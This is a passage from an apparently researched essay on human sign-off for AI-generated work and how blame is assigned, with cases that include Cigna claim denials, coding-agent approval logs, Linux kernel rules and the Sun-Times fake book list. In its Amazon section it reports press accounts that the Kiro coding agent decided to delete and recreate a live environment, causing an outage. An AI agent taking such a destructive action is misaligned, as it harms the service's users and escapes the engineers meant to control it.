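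A doctor who opened the file could sometimes have changed the outcome. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary". On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no record of an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. The number of reverts is a weak measure of software faults for the same reason.

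An employer can also reduce the time its reviewers have for work that does involve opening a file. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that she had caught errors such as the wrong patient or body part in files that nurses had prepared. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. If her account is right, management partly determined how much time she had for review.

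Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 and asked to represent a wider class. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that Cigna's reading, which required only that a medical director push the button, "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

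The ruling also shows how hard it can be for patients to know how an insurer reached a decision. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, had not gone through PxDx. Cigna had produced sworn evidence that every PxDx denial comes with its own letter, and those three had received none. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna admitted in its May 2025 answer to the complaint that it used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

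One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. No court has decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate, or whether the remaining plaintiffs can represent other patients. The California court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials ProPublica counted.

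## What an approval record proves

If the bus case went to trial, the consulting firm could produce a log entry with the partner's name, the time and the word "approved". The entry would be good evidence that someone used the partner's account to release the report that Friday, but poor evidence that anyone had checked the battery figure. A partner who spent all afternoon checking the sources would have left the same entry as one who clicked the button after four seconds. Unlike a lawyer's signature on an American court filing, the click doesn't even imply a claim to have checked.

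Software is a good place to study this problem because programmers keep much more detailed records than consultants do. A project's history normally shows who wrote each change, who approved it and when it took effect. But when a reviewer approves a change without comment, as often happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, the history doesn't show whether the reviewer read it.

### What coding tools record

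Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined what the makers of AI coding agents publish about checking and recording the agents' work. They collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, on four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code), the controls on GitHub, where many projects store and review their code, and the terms and policies of seven providers.

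They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging the change into the main code, and deploying it. They then compared the documents on five dimensions of accountability: authority (who may act), execution (who acted and under what identity), verification (who must check the work and whether anything forces them to), consequence (whom the terms make responsible), and record (what trace remains).

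Most of the providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record of that check for any of the four tools at any of the nine events. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, or what they examined. By default, someone also has to click a button before automated workflows run on code from GitHub's agent. GitHub advises them to read the code first, but the button works even if they haven't.

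GitHub's audit log keeps reviews for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change and on what basis. They seem right about the basis, unless the approver wrote it down. Their conclusion seems too strong about who endorsed the change, because GitHub also shows approvals on the pull request's page, which doesn't disappear after 180 days.

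It is hard to prove that no document describes something. Farrag and Saber originally made eight narrower claims that a tool's documentation lacked something, and later readers refuted five by finding it there. The main claim survived further reading, but they suggest weighing it against that five-in-eight error rate.

The study also covers only what companies publish, so it can't show how carefully programmers review code. Farrag and Saber cite some evidence on practice from Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Only 15.4 percent of the merged requests showed explicit reviewer involvement, and about a third of the rejected ones had no visible reason for rejection. These figures cover only what was recorded, so they don't measure how carefully reviewers read the code. Still, a written discussion seems to have some value as evidence. In an earlier study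 of three software projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components whose reviewers had participated little, including those with changes approved without discussion.

### Who the terms make responsible

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers generally let users own the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found much the same division of responsibility in the terms of general AI services, none of which accepted liability for output.

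These terms bind the provider and its customer, but not the city in the bus example, which never agreed to them. They could still stop the consulting firm from recovering its losses from the AI developer. They can also give a firm a reason to keep records. OpenAI promises some business customers protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A customer that wants this protection may have to show how it used the product.

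Treude thinks the arrangement made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected one suggestion at a time, but makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes. Checking gets harder, but the programmer still has the same duty to do it. Programmers may not know they have this duty, since it rarely appears in the product they use. Large customers may not find it in their contracts either. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output, but they found no such duty in three documents for customers with volume licences. Other law may still require those customers to take care.

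### When software gives the approval

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a product that can evaluate them. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the product can classify a pull request by risk and withhold approval if the risk is above a maximum level. Below that level, it can approve a change that meets the customer's criteria, unless Cursor's other AI reviewers report findings that need human review. It waits up to about eight minutes for those reviewers to finish. If one of them skipped the change or never started, the product decides without its findings.

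Farrag and Saber acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the terms, because a customer can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. But the approval on record looks the same whether a person or the software judged the change. If the software judged it, the customer's staff approved only the system, by choosing a risk threshold, perhaps months earlier. They may never have seen the change they are recorded as approving.

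GitHub announced in September 2026 that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires before a merge (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. cubic, another AI reviewer, can automatically approve changes it classifies as low-risk, and customers can test this feature before it submits real approvals.

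For documentation and other minor edits, skipping human review may be better than asking a busy person to click "approve". The record should then make clear that no person reviewed the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a November update, added fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews. These fields help establish who reviewed a change, but they don't show whether a human reviewer read it.

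### The Linux kernel's certificate

Each contribution to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the rule, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it.

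The certificate is mostly about where the code came from. The signer certifies that they wrote the contribution and have the right to submit it under an open-source licence, that it is based on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it, or that they are passing on, unchanged, code that someone else has certified. They also accept that the record of the contribution is public and may be kept indefinitely. The certificate does not mention reading or testing the code, so a person could break the kernel's rule on review by signing AI-generated code they had not read, and still make no false statement in the certificate.

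The kernel uses a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for someone who states that they have done a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the change out. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* has sign-offs from two people and "Reviewed-by" lines from three. A "Reviewed-by" line still depends on the reviewer's honesty, but it is clear what the reviewer is claiming. A consulting firm's "approved" could mean that the partner checked the report, that the partner trusts the analyst, or only that the invoice can go out.

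Brauner's patch proposed that contributors disclosing AI assistance write only "LLM" instead of naming the model, because the names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. A model's name doesn't show that a person checked the code, but it could help maintainers find other contributions from the same model if it later turned out to have a flaw.

### Evidence of checking

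A firm could record what approvers do before they approve, starting with which sources they open. Such a record is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If the partner opened none of the bus report's sources, they can hardly have checked them, unless they used paper copies or another computer. But the partner could also open every source and glance at each for only two seconds. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial was informative because no doctor can read a file that fast, whereas an average of ten minutes would have proved much less.

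Changes to the draft are weaker evidence of review. The analyst who edited the bus report left the invented study in, and an approver who finds a report sound should change nothing. A firm that counted edits would also encourage people to make needless ones.

Written reasons are more useful if they are specific enough to check. Since August, GitHub has let programmers record why they are resolving a comment from its AI reviewer. A reason like "Not a problem" is little help to a later reader. If the reason is "the battery cost matches page 12 of the 2024 tender", the reader can open the tender and find out whether it is true. An AI system could write that reason too, but a reader could still check it.

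The strongest evidence lets another person repeat the check. Under the Linux kernel project's guidance, an AI assistant that finds a significant bug should try to create a "reproducer", a way of triggering the bug on demand. If it can't, or can't test its fix, it must tell the maintainers, who have wasted time on unverified reports. A consultant could similarly attach the page containing each important figure, though no such page existed for the battery estimate, and list the figures nobody could confirm.

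An approval record doesn't show that the approver understands the work as a whole. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a trace of how AI shaped a piece of work can't show whether a person has genuinely adopted the resulting judgement. Ye proposes checkpoints at which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes.

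### Authors on camera

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a version of this idea for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that people can use AI to submit papers on important problems without understanding them, and then can't answer basic questions about their own results. The organisers therefore require a video in which an author explains the paper.

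STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to present the talk and be visible in the video. The talk should last 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

An author who doesn't understand the work will find it harder to produce a video than a signature, although a determined one could read out a script written by AI. A video also lacks the most revealing part of a real talk, an unexpected question from someone who knows the subject. It tests understanding rather than correctness, and an author may understand a proof well without noticing that it is wrong.

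The policy takes a lot of time. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. If each has a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. Recording them takes authors at least as long. Making viewing optional reduces the viewing time, and authors still have a reason to prepare because they don't know whether anyone will watch.

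A consulting firm could get much of the same benefit from short, unannounced conversations. Suppose a partner approves forty reports a week without reading ten of them. Each week a colleague picks two of the forty at random and asks the partner where the main figures came from. If the conversation always exposes an unread report, the chance of finding at least one within eight weeks is about 99 percent. The colleague needs to know the subject and should ask soon after the approval, before the partner has a reason to go back and study the report.

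### What the evidence costs

Recording evidence takes time away from checking. In the earlier example, two reviewers could properly check 36 documents a day at 20 minutes each. If each check also required a three-minute note, they could check 31. A detailed note can also help the other side in a lawsuit, for instance if it shows that the partner doubted the battery figure and released the report anyway. Some firms will therefore prefer to record as little as possible.

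Detailed logs are also a form of surveillance. Ye warns that they can lead to crude judgements about effort, and that workers may respond by using private tools or avoiding systems that keep logs. Ye cites a study of Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. Time logs could also treat good reviewers unfairly, because an experienced partner may take three minutes to find a weak figure that a new partner misses after half an hour of reading.

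*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found many people controlling what others could see of their effort. One worker sometimes added a grammatical error to AI-written reports so that colleagues would know a human was involved. A software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer, and took the rest of the day off. The study counted 822 cases in which people hid their effort, attention or uncertainty, or let AI hide it, and only 50 in which they avoided doing so. These numbers are rough because the interviewees were describing their own behaviour to an AI interviewer. But people who fake signs of effort for their colleagues would probably also fake them for an approval record.

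Any required record can become routine. If the approval form has a box for reasons, approvers may paste in the same sentence every week or have an AI system fill it in. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, decided that it couldn't rely on authors' formal statements about their use of AI because so many submissions appeared to break its rules. It began auditing how authors had produced their papers (NeurIPS, 2026). Farrag and Saber mention a more general objection, that reading leaves no natural trace and that a compulsory trace would show compliance rather than judgement.

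The objection is strongest against records that cover everything. Ye's checkpoints require only a person who can defend the judgements that matter most, not a history of every prompt and revision. For the bus report, the firm might have asked the partner for one sentence on where the battery cost came from and how they had confirmed it. The partner could still have lied, but only by inventing a specific check that the analyst or the city could later disprove.

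## Whether the approver deserves the blame

Suppose the city establishes that the partner read the summary that Friday, skimmed the rest of the report and clicked "approve". To blame the partner fairly for the 200 buses, the city would also need to know whether the partner could have done better.

Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge before they hold someone responsible. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it, and the partner could have asked for the battery study.

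### The responsibility gap

Some machines may make these conditions impossible for anyone to meet. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. A person who follows the manual can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias argued that this division breaks down when a machine keeps learning while in use. For example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting, which proves expensive. Nobody programmed the lift to wait, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that it would. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, because nobody had enough control. This problem is called the responsibility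 gap. He thought society would have to find a way to deal with the gap, because people would not give up such machines.

Matthias considered something like an approval step in a footnote, but dismissed it. A human expert could verify every diagnosis by a system that detects lung cancer and take responsibility for it. But the system was meant for places without such experts, and Matthias wrote that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Firms now use AI alongside the experts they already employ, because checking a draft takes less of an expert's time than writing it. The partner could have held the bus report back until someone produced the study, and so had more control over it than anyone had over the lift. Matthias also recognised that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, which is closer to the position of a partner with forty reports to approve.

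Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a machine's behaviour depends more on the practices people set up around it than on how complex it is. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) take a similar view of government offices in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They attribute any loss of responsibility when an office adopts AI to the way people designed the system and the office. They also require that people who work with an AI system be able to verify that it is working correctly.

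Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that there is an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. In his view, many people are responsible for the harm, and the difficulty is dealing with them all. His account fits the bus report better than Matthias's, since the analyst, the partner and the manager who set the deadline could each have done something about the battery figure. But the approver may still end up with everyone else's share of the blame as well as their own, because their name is on the report and they are the easiest to find.

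Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has been too narrow, because AI can weaken at least four kinds of responsibility:

- culpability, which means deserving blame for wrongdoing
- moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, which a doctor can't fulfil if a diagnosis came from software the doctor doesn't understand
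- public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens
- active responsibility, the duty to look ahead and prevent harm, which people may neglect if they don't realise they have it.

If the partner should have asked for the study, there is no gap in culpability in the bus case. There may still be gaps in the other three, and dismissing the partner would not fix them. The partner can't explain where the figure came from, city officials can't give residents a good reason for the purchase, and nobody at the firm seems to have thought it was their job to check the sources.

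### Taking responsibility by signing

If nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, perhaps someone could accept it voluntarily. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Some firms seem to treat an approver's signature as a similar acceptance.

Kiener thinks this can't work because the commander's agreement doesn't affect whether they deserve blame. If the commander did nothing wrong, blame is inappropriate, whatever they agreed to. If they did something wrong, such as sending an untested weapon into a crowded town, they deserve blame even if they never volunteered for it.

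Kiener thinks a person can voluntarily take on a duty to answer for the harm. Kiener compares this to a promise, which creates an obligation simply because someone chooses to make it. Someone who helped to develop or use an AI system can make themselves answerable to the people it harmed, even after the event. They then owe those people an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. A stranger can't do this, because an apology from someone with no connection to the harm would mean little.

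Signing may matter more than Kiener's argument against the commander suggests, because it can change what counts as doing wrong. A passer-by who reads the bus report without checking the battery study has done nothing wrong, but a partner who promised the client to check it and then skims the report has broken a promise and deserves blame for that. The promise covers only what the partner agreed to do, so if they had checked carefully and missed an error that any competent reviewer would have missed, they would owe the city an explanation but would not deserve blame.

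### Signing under an employer's orders

A promise made under duress doesn't bind the person who made it. An employer who tells an employee to sign by five o'clock or lose their job isn't using force, but the employee has little choice.

Kiener allows for jobs that come with a duty to answer for harm. Such a duty seems fair for a partner, who knew what the promotion involved, earns more because of it and could have turned it down. It seems much less fair for a junior employee whose manager adds them to a list of approvers without asking.

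Accepting a role voluntarily also doesn't mean accepting whatever the employer later adds to it. If the partner agreed to answer for five reports a week and the firm raised the number to forty, staying in the job is weak evidence that they agreed to the other thirty-five. A better test is whether the partner could have refused a particular report without being penalized. Debby Day, the former Cigna doctor, said her managers told her to work faster or risk losing her job. If so, she can hardly have volunteered to answer for mistakes caused by the faster pace.

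Pressure can excuse an approver for skipping a check they had no time for, but it is a much weaker excuse for saying they did it. It also does little to remove the duty to explain. A reluctant approver can still tell the city what happened, and if the firm allowed ten minutes per report, the city will learn more from hearing that than from an apology.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, but this protects the technology at the person's expense. One of the paper's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

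Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

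The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The angle eventually became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

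The official French report described several causes, including the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and their response. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that sensors of this kind could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand. The autopilot handed over control as designed, which met its certification requirements. Elish argues that, by that standard, the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

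The pilots had enough information and time to recover from the stall, and Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes. She argues that they took more of the blame than their control over the situation justified.

An office approver can be in a similar position to the pilots. The partner spends most of the week approving sound reports, gets little practice at finding bad ones, and works for a firm that knows its AI invents sources. But a partner who is unsure about a report can leave it unapproved, while a pilot over the Atlantic can't decline to fly the plane. The firm also causes the partner's shortage of time and could end it. The comparison is therefore strongest when the firm punishes refusals, or when a careful reviewer would not have found the error.

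One way to tell a crumple zone from carelessness is to ask whether a competent, careful person in the same job, with the same time and tools, would have caught the error. If that person probably would have, the approver was careless. If most such people would have missed it, it is unfair to blame the approver, and replacing them won't prevent the next error.

Someone can also be careless and still take too much of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The police said the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's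 tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. Vasquez deserved some blame, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and she was the only one to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge the same mistake differently depending on the AI's output. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

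In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same.

Some of that difference is reasonable, because an alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the alerts are wrong. If nine in ten are false alarms, a radiologist who looks again, sees nothing and moves on is acting sensibly, but will sometimes be wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist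 when they learn otherwise.

A follow-up in March 2026 tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleeding, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the result and missed the bleeding both times. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist read it twice.

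The participants may have been giving the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Either would be sensible to consider, since negligence depends on how much care someone took. The result also gives hospitals a reason to adopt a second reading as legal protection, whether or not it catches more bleeding.

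*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American and German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

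American participants rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher for the same treatment when the AI had recommended it. A doctor who gave the non-standard dose was rated 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03. German physicians, who might serve as court experts, rated the non-standard dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's advice made no clear difference to their view of the standard dose. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

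These were written scenarios, without a trial or a jury discussion, and AJMC (2026) notes that researchers still need to find out how much such opinions affect real cases. Still, an approver who overrules the AI and is wrong may look worse than one who agrees with it and is equally wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, thinks this encourages radiologists not to disagree with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients. Approvers are supposed to disagree when the AI is wrong, and this kind of blame discourages them from doing so.

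### Amazon and "user error"

Blame can also serve a company's interests. In December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one of the 39 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending. Amazon acknowledges the failure but disputes the press account of its cause.

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee reportedly said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

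Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage could both be largely true. Someone may have given Kiro permissions it shouldn't have had, and Kiro may then have used them to delete something it should have left alone. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro deleted anything. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but many engineers would have hesitated first. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the tool worked properly.

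Amazon didn't publicly name or punish an engineer, although "user error" sounds like a crumple zone. It changed its process by requiring peer review for access to live systems. If that review was missing in December, the user who made the error was working without a safeguard that Amazon now considers necessary, and some of the blame belongs to whoever left it out.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on a meeting about outages in Amazon's online shop, which is separate from AWS. An internal briefing reportedly described a "trend of incidents" linked in part to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* stated as fact that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement and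 said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

If a company did adopt such a rule, its senior engineers would have reason to worry about being blamed. The briefing quoted by The Decoder listed, as one of the causes, new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". An engineer who approved a faulty change under those conditions could fairly reply that the company had known its safeguards were incomplete.

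### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

When no one at a firm approves the work, the blame can pass from one company to another. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer. Ten of them did not exist but were attributed to real authors, including a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to write the list and had not checked it. King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst, had supplied the supplement to the *Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*.

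Buscaglia accepted all the blame. King Features stopped working with him and said he had broken its rules on AI. The *Sun-Times* said at first that its newsroom had not created or approved the supplement. Its owner, Chicago Public Media, later admitted that it had not reviewed such material because it assumed the supplier had.

Buscaglia deserved a good deal of blame. He knew that AI had produced the list, and he could have searched for the titles in a few minutes. He had more control over the list than anyone else, so he was not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But he had no say in whether anyone at King Features or the newspaper read it before it was printed. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but the list was still published with ten nonexistent books. The newspaper first defended itself by saying that its newsroom had not approved the list, which was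 closer to an admission, since readers had bought the *Sun-Times* and not a King Features product.

Dropping one freelancer also does nothing to prevent the next false list if the syndicator trusts the writer and the newspaper trusts the syndicator. Chicago Public Media's admission was more useful because it identified a review that readers would have expected and nobody had done.

### What makes blame fair

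It is fair to blame an approver only if they had enough time, information and competence to catch the error, and the authority to refuse. Romanchuk and Bondar make a similar distinction between authority and capacity. If any of these was missing, some of the blame belongs to whoever failed to provide it. None of this affects whether the firm must compensate the city.

An approver deserves blame for missing an error only if there was time for the check that would have revealed it, and even a generous average time per report may not be enough. But a partner who had no time to verify all sixty pages may still have had ten minutes to check the figure on which the city's purchase depended. Lack of time excuses an approver from the checks it ruled out, but the approver is still responsible for choosing poorly among the rest.

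An informed approver has access to the sources and knows which parts AI produced and how it tends to fail. If the analyst had told the partner that a colleague wrote the report from scratch, the partner would have had much less reason to suspect that a study was fictitious. The blame would then fall mainly on the analyst.

The approver must also be competent to judge the work. A firm that asks a tax specialist to approve a report on buses can't fairly blame them for missing a technical mistake about batteries, but it can blame them for missing the invented study, because anyone can ask to see a source. An approver who knows the subject is beyond them should say so, and deserves some blame if they sign anyway.

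An approver's authority to refuse has to work in practice. If nobody at the firm has ever rejected a report, the reports may all have been good, or people may have learned that rejecting one ends badly for them. The firm could find out which by asking what happened to the last person who delayed a release. If a manager overrules an approver's objection, the manager should take the blame for what follows, and the record should include the manager's name.

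If the partner had only the bus report to approve that Friday, they were careless, because they had the time and the right to ask for the study, and the firm's business gave them good reason to ask. If they had forty reports and had already told the firm that they couldn't read them all, most of the blame belongs to whoever kept the number at forty. If they had forty and could safely have complained but never did, they share the blame with the firm. In all three cases, if the city understood "approved" to mean that the partner had reviewed the report, the partner is to blame for letting the city believe it.

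## What is lost when no human approves the work

Suppose that after the bus affair, the consulting firm stops requiring a partner to approve each report. Its AI system now drafts the report, runs some automated checks and emails the result to the client. Partners save the time they spent on reviews, and nobody will blame them for skimming a report. A city that receives a bad report can still sue the firm.

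### The argument for keeping an approver

Without an approver, nobody at the firm reads a report before it takes effect. The first person to read it is the client, who may already be relying on it.

When no human approves reports before they go out, nobody can stop a particular bad one. The firm can switch the whole system off, but to hold back a single report that contains an invented study, someone would have to know the report existed and doubt it.

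Nobody at the firm can explain the report from their own knowledge either. If the city asks why the firm estimated the cost of batteries at half the real figure, the firm can search its logs or ask the AI system, which will produce a plausible answer. But no one at the firm considered the figure and decided to accept it, so the firm would have to reconstruct an explanation afterward, probably with a lawsuit in mind.

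The firm also learns less from its mistakes. An approver can catch errors before they harm the client and tell the people who run the system when the same kind keeps appearing. Without an approver, the firm hears only about the errors that clients notice. The city took eight months to notice the error about batteries.

When no human approves a firm's reports, the firm still pays for any errors in them. That gives it a reason to prevent errors, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to do so. Removing the approver can therefore leave the firm liable for a report that nobody is able to take responsibility for.

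### Responsibility for the system

Defenders of removing human approval can reply that token approval never provided any of this. The partner who skimmed the bus report didn't stop it, couldn't explain it and learned nothing from it. If the firm dropped that partner's approval, it would lose only a click, and clients would no longer be misled into thinking that someone had read their reports.

People can also be responsible for the AI system as a whole, and an executive in that role may have more influence over the firm's reports than a partner with forty to approve. Human reviewers can even make an accurate system's decisions worse.

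This reply is mostly right about the partner who skims, but even poor approval is sometimes useful. A quick look might have caught the contradictory figures in EY Canada's loyalty report. An approver who reads nothing still gives a worried analyst someone to warn. The firm could also improve a bad approval step instead of removing it. If it cut the partner's load from forty reports to five, the partner would have time to stop a report, explain it and learn from it.

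The executive responsible for the AI system can tell the city why the firm thought it was fit to draft transport reports, but not why the firm believed that particular battery figure. For some work, the first explanation is enough. An English law firm and those running a medical pilot program in Utah have both had to decide what could replace an expert's approval.

### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether it is too late to claim and whether the debtor can pay. It then drafts letters and, if necessary, the court papers, up to trial.

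According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action. At an assumed rate of £100 an hour, £2 pays for 72 seconds of a solicitor's time, so the business could hardly work at these prices if a solicitor had to approve every letter.

Instead, the client approves each step. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded Garfield, says that the client provides the facts, while the system provides the knowledge of procedure and recommends what to do. A client can see that a letter demands £7,000 for a £700 invoice, but probably can't see that it ignores a good defence or that the claim names the wrong company in a group. Client approval can therefore be substantive review of the facts, but it is close to token approval of the law. It also ensures that Garfield doesn't take anyone to court without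 the client's consent, which matters even if the client knows no law.

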